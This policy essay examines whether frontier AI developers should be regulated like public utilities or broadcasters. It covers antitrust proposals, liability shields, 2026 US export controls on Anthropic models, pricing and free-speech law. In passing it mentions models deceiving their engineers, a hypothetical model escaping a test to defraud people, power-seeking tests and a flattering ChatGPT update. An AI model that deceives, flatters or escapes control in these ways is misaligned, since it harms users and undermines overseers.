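Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, argues that lawmakers never had a checklist for deciding what counted as a public utility. They reasoned by family resemblance, and at various times the family has included railways, banks, telegraphs, insurers and slaughterhouses. Its members tend to provide something that many other activities depend on, and to sell services instead of goods, which gives the provider power over people who cannot get the service elsewhere. Competition also works badly in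 their markets, for any of several reasons:

- One or a few firms can serve the whole market most efficiently.
- The service becomes more valuable as more people use it.
- Customers have only one practical supplier, or find it expensive to switch.
- Firms have to connect with one another, as postal services do across borders.

Being a natural monopoly is therefore one way to qualify, but it isn't required. Sitaraman also lists goals besides low prices. Governments have used utility law to build networks quickly, keep service reliable, stop favouritism and extend access to everyone.

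In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) divide the AI industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. When they wrote, ChatGPT was an application that used OpenAI's GPT-4 model, which ran in Microsoft's cloud on chips that Nvidia designed and TSMC made. A few firms dominate the lower layers, while new applications appear constantly. Narechania and Sitaraman want rules set in advance because they expect antitrust cases brought after the damage is done to work less well.

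Their first tool is structural separation, which stops a company that controls one layer from competing in another that depends on it. Congress did this to railways in 1906, when it barred them from carrying most goods they produced themselves. In AI, the main target is cloud computing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold roughly two-thirds of that market, according to *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* (Ramzanali, 2025), and can favour their own AI businesses when they allocate computing power.

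Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat whose Seattle district includes Amazon's headquarters, has proposed separating companies that own AI infrastructure from companies that own AI systems, much as Congress separated commercial from investment banking after the 1929 crash. Saxena (2026), in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*, reports that Jayapal confirmed Amazon Web Services would have to choose between the two and sell one. Her framework would also require federal charters and safety testing, so it combines a kind of licence with separation, a tool from utility law.

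Nondiscrimination rules would apply to cloud services and, above all, to AI models. Anthropic takes 40% of the revenue from selling other businesses access to models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, according to Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, whose figures appear in Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI*. All three also sell applications that compete with their customers' products. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) proposes a rule modelled on net neutrality, which bars internet providers from favouring some websites over others.

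In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, a maker of coding software, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models. Anthropic said that its computing capacity was limited and that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Not wanting to supply a rival is a normal commercial reason, but a utility could not refuse a paying customer because a rival might buy that customer.

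Interoperability, the third tool, would require companies to make their systems work with one another, so that customers could switch or combine suppliers. In a 2025 paper summarised in the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the Vanderbilt group applies it mainly to the cloud, alongside separation and neutrality. Narechania and Sitaraman also include rate regulation among their tools, but the group's later papers on clouds and models emphasise equal treatment more than price-setting. Another of its papers deals with a possible crash in AI investment, after which Congress would turn stranded data centres into a public cloud.

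The Vanderbilt scholars would impose these duties without offering developers a privilege in exchange. They argue that the companies' existing market power is reason enough to regulate them. Their position is closer to *Munn v. Illinois*, in which the grain elevators had received nothing from the state, than to the regulatory compact.

Others use the word "utility" more loosely. *Treat AI Like a Public Utility*, a July 2025 essay in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, compares AI models to electric infrastructure and pairs utility regulation with a public jobs programme for displaced workers. The essay begins with safety risks, citing evidence that models could help people make biological weapons and could deceive their own engineers. Utility commissions have little experience with such dangers, and equal access to a model would not reduce them.

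Several writers were more concerned with access for individuals. In a February conference keynote, Frischmann (2026) discussed unequal access to AI in light of universal service, the long-standing policy of making telecommunications affordable to everyone. In November, Reslan, Malfacini and Chen (2026) asked in *Access to Generative AI* whether AI is following other technologies that went from privilege to right once people could not take part in society without them.

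Tech Policy Press' *To Avoid a Tokenocracy, Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems* sets out a more specific plan. The Treasury would buy AI services in bulk, and each person would receive a monthly allowance of tokens, the units in which AI companies measure use, to spend with any certified provider. The money could come from a levy on the revenue of large frontier developers, or from the Universal Service Fund, which already subsidises telephone and internet access. The plan would guarantee the public a minimum amount of AI use, but it would not impose a duty to serve on developers. The government would negotiate with willing sellers, and developers would owe at most the levy.

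### Legal protection in exchange for oversight

The policy analyst Dean Ball, who later worked on AI at the White House, proposes the most explicit bargain. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would let developers choose to submit to private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. In return for a developer meeting a heightened standard of care, certified by one of these bodies, people harmed by a customer's misuse of its model could not sue the developer for damages. Developers without a certificate would face the ordinary law. Several bodies could compete, with safeguards against lowering standards to attract developers.

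Ball's argument relies on a comparison with utilities. A fraud victim cannot sue the telephone company merely because the fraudster used a telephone. Nobody holds a power company responsible for what criminals do with electricity, but it can be liable if its own badly maintained line starts a fire. Ball would apply a similar distinction to AI. A developer could still be sued if its model escaped from a test and began defrauding people by itself. Courts would also struggle to decide which misuses of a general-purpose intelligence a developer should have foreseen.

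The comparison is weaker than it looks because AI developers can train models to refuse requests, and many monitor how customers use them. A power company cannot see what its customers do with electricity or block only the criminal uses. Ball himself lists such monitoring among the safeguards that good governance should encourage. Telephone and power companies also had duties on service and price, and Ball's exchange includes neither. ARI rejects immunity altogether, and OpenAI opposes "blanket safe harbors".

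Congress could also grant protection from state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reports that the draft would require independent safety audits and incident reports, and would override state laws on model development for three years. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), CAISI would run the safety regime on $100 million a year, and federal and state attorneys general would share enforcement. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project says in Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft gives up state protections "for nothing in return". That is an overstatement, because the audits and reports would be new federal duties, but they address different harms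 from the child-safety and civil-rights laws that Haworth wants to keep.

Some developers also want more certainty under antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Ball warns that companies risk breaking the law if they pool safety information directly, and suggests that a government or private body act as a go-between. OpenAI asks for "legal certainty" so that developers can share threat intelligence, testing methods and lessons from incidents. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a precedent, since it lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. Roll Call reports that the Trahan–Obernolte draft would extend the act through fiscal 2035.

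Much of this cooperation may not need a waiver. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. An agreement to delay dangerous models might do more for safety than any exchange of test results, but it is harder to allow because competitors would be agreeing to limit what they sell, which antitrust law exists to prevent. A waiver broad enough to allow it would give developers some of the protection from competition that utilities enjoyed. Neither OpenAI's blueprint nor the 2015 Act contains a waiver that broad.

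| Proposal | What the developer gets | What the developer owes | Who enforces it | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety licence: Altman, 2023 | Permission to operate | Compliance with safety standards | A new federal agency | Loss of the licence |
| Safety testing: OpenAI, 2026 | Freedom from state laws on the same risks | Tests before release, audits, incident reports | CAISI tests but cannot block | Unspecified "enforceable consequences" |
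| Safety supervision: ARI | Relief from equivalent or weaker state rules | Minimum standards, inspections, quarterly reports | Federal regulator and courts | Penalties, emergency halts and recalls |
| Safety testing: Anthropic's leaked draft | Freedom from some state laws | Safety evaluation | Government, through a court | A block on the model |
| Utility-style duties: Narechania and Sitaraman | No new privilege | Separation, equal treatment, interoperability | A regulator applying rules set in advance | Orders to change terms or sell a business |
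| Legal protection: Ball | Protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse | A certified standard of care | Private bodies under government oversight | Loss of the protection |
| Legal protection: Trahan and Obernolte | Three years' freedom from state laws on model development | Audits and incident reports | CAISI, federal and state attorneys general | Legal action |

### American practice in 2026

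While these plans circulated, the Trump administration took control of some releases without a new law. In April Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch. Section 3(c) of the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

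Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users. On 26 June the department let the company supply Mythos 5 to a small set of approved organisations, and both models became available again on 1 July.

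OpenAI followed on 26 June, releasing GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman wrote that the company had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. Stratfor's *Laissez Faire Licensing* reports that OpenAI objected to making such vetting "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The following week, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials were also deciding which companies could have early access to future models. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not give approvals.

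Critics with different politics called this a licensing system in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, describes the voluntary programme as an involuntary preapproval regime. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, makes the same case at length. The description fits June and July well, since two leading developers held back models until officials agreed. OpenAI complied with a request, but the government had just forced a competitor's models off the market.

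The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare analysis, that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether developers could share their models with other governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two sources are not independent. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

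This system lacks most of what made the older arrangements a bargain. Broadcasters had a public interest standard that was vague but written in statute, and they knew when their licences would expire, whereas AI developers have no published criteria to meet and no fixed term. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies, although a company can still bring constitutional claims. A developer that cooperates gets no protected market, fair return or shield from lawsuits in exchange. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reports doubts about whether the arrangement is worthwhile for developers.

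There is also no duty to serve the public. A utility must get permission before it stops serving customers, but Anthropic needed permission to resume service. There is no nondiscrimination rule either, and the government itself can influence who gets access first. The Center for American Progress warns that officials could secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other. It offers no evidence that this has happened, and it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress.

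## Do the conditions behind the older bargains hold for frontier AI?

The conditions under which utilities and broadcasters took on public duties hold only partly for frontier AI. One set of wires could serve a city more cheaply than two, and two nearby stations could not use the same frequency. The state therefore had something valuable to grant, and the people it shut out had a claim to something in return. With frontier AI, safety also creates conflicts that electricity companies rarely faced.

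### Natural monopoly

Narechania and Sitaraman argue that costs push the market for AI models towards a handful of firms. Training a model is expensive but answering one more query is cheap, so the average cost of a query falls as a developer gains users. The developer can also use their queries to improve the model, which attracts more users, and the first developer in a market may gain a lead that no rival can close.

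Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, argue that imitation is too quick and cheap for frontier AI to be a natural monopoly. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a better one, V3, for just over $5 million. Critics pointed out that this figure leaves out earlier research, but so does OpenAI's, and other companies can now repeat the work without redoing the research. Goldstein and Salib estimate that freely available models lag the best ones by about six months. The lag is short partly because the cost of training a model to a given standard has halved about every eight months, and partly because ability rises slowly with computing power, so a developer must spend many times more than its rivals for a modest lead.

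Goldstein and Salib also doubt the value of user data. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems and training strengthens whatever produced the correct answers. Progress depends on how well engineers design the practice environments. Too much training on users' reactions can make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering. They concede that user data could matter again for jobs that engineers cannot easily simulate, such as an electrician's.

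By the strict definition, AI might qualify as a natural monopoly. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a leading model costs perhaps $1 billion to train and $5 billion a year to run. One firm would spend $6 billion, while two firms that each trained a model and split the users would spend $7 billion. But the extra $1 billion is small beside OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $13 billion, and customers benefit from the competition. OpenAI launched its o3 model at $10 per million input tokens, then launched the better GPT-5 in August 2025 at $1.25. Mobile telephone networks have similar economics. Lawrence, in *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?*, points out that three large American networks compete even though each required billions of dollars of investment.

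By March 2026 OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $25 billion a year and Anthropic was catching up, according to a report in The Information that Goldstein and Salib cite. A market of that size has room for several developers, though not necessarily profitable ones. Goldstein and Salib think the leading companies lose money mainly because they invest heavily in research and growth.

Data centres are a bigger obstacle to newcomers. Narechania and Sitaraman quote one description of cloud networks as more expensive to build than cellular networks. Moving between clouds is also difficult, and some businesses say they would not switch even for a 20% discount. Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave chips and cloud computing out of their argument, and Narechania and Sitaraman have a stronger case on those than on models.

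Many of the close followers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that these will do much to restrain the largest companies. Some come with conditions, such as the Llama 3.1 licence's requirement that Meta approve any application with more than 700 million users. And a company using an open model at scale may still depend on one of the dominant cloud providers.

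Frontier AI looks more like a market with a few large firms and close followers than a natural monopoly. That weakens the case for an exclusive franchise but not for equal treatment. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) predicts that models will become commodities and that their developers will seek profits in applications, where they can lock customers in and disadvantage competitors that rely on their models.

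### Pricing a model like a power station

Suppose a commission regulated an AI developer's prices as it would an electricity company's. The developer spends $1 billion on a model, and the commission lets it write off the cost evenly over ten years and earn 9% a year on what remains. After two years, the model has a book value of $800 million. In the third year, customers would pay $100 million in depreciation and $72 million in return, or $172 million before operating costs.

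Meanwhile, training gets cheaper. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that it becomes about six times more efficient each year. After two years, a 36-fold gain would let a newcomer train an equal model for about $28 million. It could recover that sum in one year, with a 9% return, by charging its customers about $30 million. These figures ignore salaries and failed experiments, and the rate is uncertain. But even if costs only halved every eight months, an equal model would cost $125 million, far below the $800 million on the books.

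If the commission keeps newcomers out, customers pay the difference of about $772 million through their prices. If it lets them in, customers leave and the developer is left with a stranded cost. Its shareholders take that loss unless the government adds a charge to customers' bills, as most states that opened their electricity markets did, or covers it with taxes. The commission could instead value the model at its replacement cost. Shareholders would again take the loss, and investors who foresaw this would demand a much higher return before financing the next model.

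A shorter write-off avoids most of the stranded cost. Over two years, customers would pay $590 million in the first year and $545 million in the second, leaving nothing on the books. But the first year's charge would be about three times the $190 million under the ten-year plan, and the commission would have to predict how soon the model would become obsolete.

Price control also requires a commission to define what customers are paying for. This is harder for AI models, which change from year to year, than for a standard product like a kilowatt-hour. Goldstein and Salib warn that the government would have to set quality standards for a protected monopolist, or invite bids to meet a specification, when even leading researchers disagree about which methods will work. Goldstein and Salib would instead let many companies make large bets, most of which will fail. If the leaders earn high profits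 for a few months before followers catch up, those profits reward innovation.

This is a good argument against a protected monopoly with regulated prices. It is weaker against the separation and equal-treatment rules that the Vanderbilt scholars emphasise, because those rules are meant to bring in more competitors. Data centres also suit utility pricing better than models do, since their buildings and power connections can last for decades.

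### Scarcity and what the state could grant

Tom Wheeler chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, when it oversaw more than three million spectrum licences. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he argues that these licences came to protect their holders from competition and gave them economic power, then political power, which they used to weaken their duties. He expects the same if the government gives the largest AI developers a "golden ticket".

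He adds that models, unlike frequencies, are not scarce, because anyone can download an open one. He compares unlicensed AI to pirate radio. The FCC once traced an illegal station to a laptop and an off-the-shelf transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. An unlicensed model might likewise be weaker than a licensed one and still do a lot of good or harm.

The comparison with pirate radio probably understates the difficulty. A pirate station reveals its position whenever it broadcasts, while someone can run a downloaded model in private. Open models have also become much more capable since Wheeler wrote in February 2024. By the end of that year, anyone could copy DeepSeek's V3, which was far better than GPT-4. But the largest open models need more computing power than most people own. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that making cloud providers liable for misuse could push them to screen their customers.

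Wheeler would keep the safety standards and new agency from Altman's 2023 proposal but drop the licence. The standards would cover every provider and address a product's effects rather than its design. His example is Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that had to meet FCC limits on radio emissions. Government, industry and civil society would write the AI standards together, and the agency would approve and enforce them.

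The FCC's device rules differ less from a safety licence than Wheeler suggests. They generally bar a company from selling a device they cover until it has shown that the device complies. This is a form of permission, available to any company that meets the standard. The leading proposals for AI safety licences do not limit the number of holders either. Wheeler's warning about exclusion applies to them mainly if compliance is so expensive that only the largest developers can afford it.

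A frontier AI licence is worth much less to its holder than a broadcast frequency or a utility's service territory. A frequency is valuable because the government keeps others off it. The government can also take it back and give it to someone else, as happened when a new group took over WLBT's channel in Jackson, Mississippi. An AI model belongs to the company that built it, so revoking the licence would take a product off the market without freeing anything for a replacement to use.

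The government could offer developers some scarce things, such as priority for electricity connections, federal land for data centres or time on a public cloud. An electricity connection is the closest match to a broadcast frequency, because when one data centre takes the available capacity, another has to wait. Companies that already have plenty of computing power would have less reason to accept duties in exchange. Protection from lawsuits or state laws might appeal to them more, but it would not keep rivals out. An exclusive franchise would keep rivals out, but it would create a monopoly that is not economically necessary.

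### Serving everyone and refusing some

A utility has to supply everyone who asks and pays, but under most safety proposals AI developers should refuse to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and may need to cut off customers who keep asking.

Utility law never required companies to serve everyone. Electricity companies can disconnect people who do not pay or whose wiring is dangerous. The Communications Act bars telephone companies only from "unjust or unreasonable" discrimination. Under the Wire Act of 1961, a telephone company must cut off a line once police notify it in writing that a customer is using the line for illegal gambling. The company is immune from damages for doing so, and the customer can ask a court to restore service.

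These precedents resolve part of the conflict, because a developer that refuses everyone instructions for making a pathogen is limiting its service without discriminating between customers. They are harder to apply when the same request is legitimate from one person and dangerous from another. A question about how a virus spreads may come from a vaccine researcher or an attacker, and the developer usually sees only the words. An unpaid bill or a police notice is much easier to verify than someone's intentions. Developers could verify researchers and give them wider access, but they would then need fair rules for who qualifies.

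Safety can also be a pretext. The Bell System, which once ran most American telephone service, barred customers from attaching other companies' equipment and said this protected the network. In its 1968 *Carterfone* decision, the FCC ruled that Bell could exclude only devices that caused actual harm. Lawrence reports that the number of equipment firms nearly doubled between 1967 and 1972. The FCC later replaced Bell's judgement with published technical standards.

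An AI developer could likewise refuse to supply a competitor by calling its application unsafe. Brookings would make equal access to models "subject to national security and safety protections", but does not say who would decide whether a refusal was justified. A regulator could publish standards, as the FCC did, although a detailed list of forbidden requests would help attackers get around it. Confidential rules with an independent appeal might work better, though they would be less transparent.

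### Keeping a service running

Utility law also bars a company from withdrawing service without permission, whereas several safety plans would let the government withdraw a model quickly. The two models that Anthropic had to withdraw in June 2026 were unavailable for 18 days, according to the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group. When the Commerce Department lifted the controls, it reserved the right to reimpose them "should circumstances change".

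The two aims are compatible if the duty of continuity covers the service and not a particular model. Federal regulators can close a nuclear reactor, and the utility then has to supply its customers from other plants. A licence could similarly require an AI developer to keep an older, tested model available when it withdraws a new one. This would help less if a customer's product relied on abilities that the older model lacked, or if all the developer's models had the same fault.

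A developer could also run out of money. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues that the leading laboratories may never be profitable and could collapse if investors lose confidence. A bankrupt utility normally keeps operating, as California's PG&E did after its 2019 bankruptcy filing. A court could keep a model running too, but only if someone paid for the computing.

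### Free speech

In *Red Lion*, the Supreme Court upheld rules on what broadcasters had to air because frequencies were scarce. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), it declined to extend that reasoning to the internet, which it said "can hardly be considered a 'scarce' expressive commodity". AI developers can argue that scarcity doesn't justify regulating them either. A licence that required a model's answers to be balanced would probably be unconstitutional if those answers count as speech.

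The Supreme Court has not settled whether the First Amendment protects AI models or their output. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to protect output as the speech of the people who use a model, but not of the model itself. They think the First Amendment probably also covers training algorithms, which engineers use to communicate ideas, but not a model's weights, which are instructions to a machine.

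On this view, the government can still require approval before release, but courts would treat the requirement as a prior restraint, a rule requiring people to get permission before they speak. Mark and Scher explain that officials would need clear standards, have to decide promptly and bear the burden of justifying a refusal. Developers would also need access to a court.

The legal standard then depends on what the government tests. A rule about behaviour, such as whether a model seeks power or deceives its developers, may count as content-neutral, and the government would have to show only an important interest. A rule against instructions for biological weapons concerns content, so the government would need a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. Mark and Scher think such a rule could meet that standard. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme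 Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups even training in peaceful conflict resolution. TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, argues that most current proposals would fail the standard. But its examples are bans on AI companions for minors and on expert advice from AI, which are much broader than a rule about weapons.

Requiring developers to publish information raises a separate problem under the First Amendment. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe a challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI to a California law that makes developers summarise their training data. In March a federal judge refused to block the law, but examined it more strictly than courts have usually examined requirements to disclose facts. The case is now before an appeals court that earlier blocked a California law requiring online services to report on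 the risks their products posed to children. Sokhansanj and Arnold conclude that legislators should ask for facts, not judgements. That is hard to apply to safety reports, because deciding how much danger a test score indicates requires judgement.

### Capture and political pressure

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused safety advocates of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", as quoted in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that regulation would entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors. Anthropic does have an interest in the outcome, but whether a rule entrenches it depends on how the rule is designed. A threshold like ARI's, at $100 million of training costs a year, exempts small developers, who would be hurt most if everyone had to do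 the same paperwork.

According to Fortune (2026), Sacks also objects that an AI regulator would create long queues and handicap the United States against China. The article's writer responds with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's quip that a San Francisco sandwich shop faces more regulation than OpenAI. The comparison illustrates how lightly the government regulates AI, but it is not evidence that a new agency would be quick. A better answer to the complaint about queues would be a legal deadline after which a developer could release its model anyway, though this could let through a model that no one had finished testing.

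A regulator could also be captured less obviously, by depending on the companies for knowledge. Utility commissions already know less than the companies they regulate, and the gap in AI may be wider. The Trahan–Obernolte draft would give CAISI $100 million a year to oversee an industry in which OpenAI alone already had annualized revenue of more than $25 billion. An AI regulator would have one advantage over a utility commission, because competing developers have the expertise and motive to challenge one another's claims.

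A vague standard increases the danger of political pressure, as the fight over ABC's licences showed. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met principles of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". The government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator, but a broad public interest standard could give officials a way to press the same preferences on every licensed model.

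Officials can also apply pressure without a formal licence. The Economist's *Donald Trump’s AI regime is opaque, unpredictable — and unsustainable* cites a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Altman to warn him against releasing a model without prior approval. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) argues that the June order's promise not to require licences is meaningless if the government can restrict a model after release. Sacks said the action against Anthropic was only about keeping people from a "cyber weapon", but outsiders have no good way to check that without published criteria.

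Precise criteria would leave officials less discretion but can go out of date quickly. ARI's threshold depends partly on how many computing operations a developer uses in training. As training becomes more efficient, developers can build equally capable models with fewer operations, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. A test based on dangerous capabilities would cover such models, but officials would have to decide what counted as dangerous.
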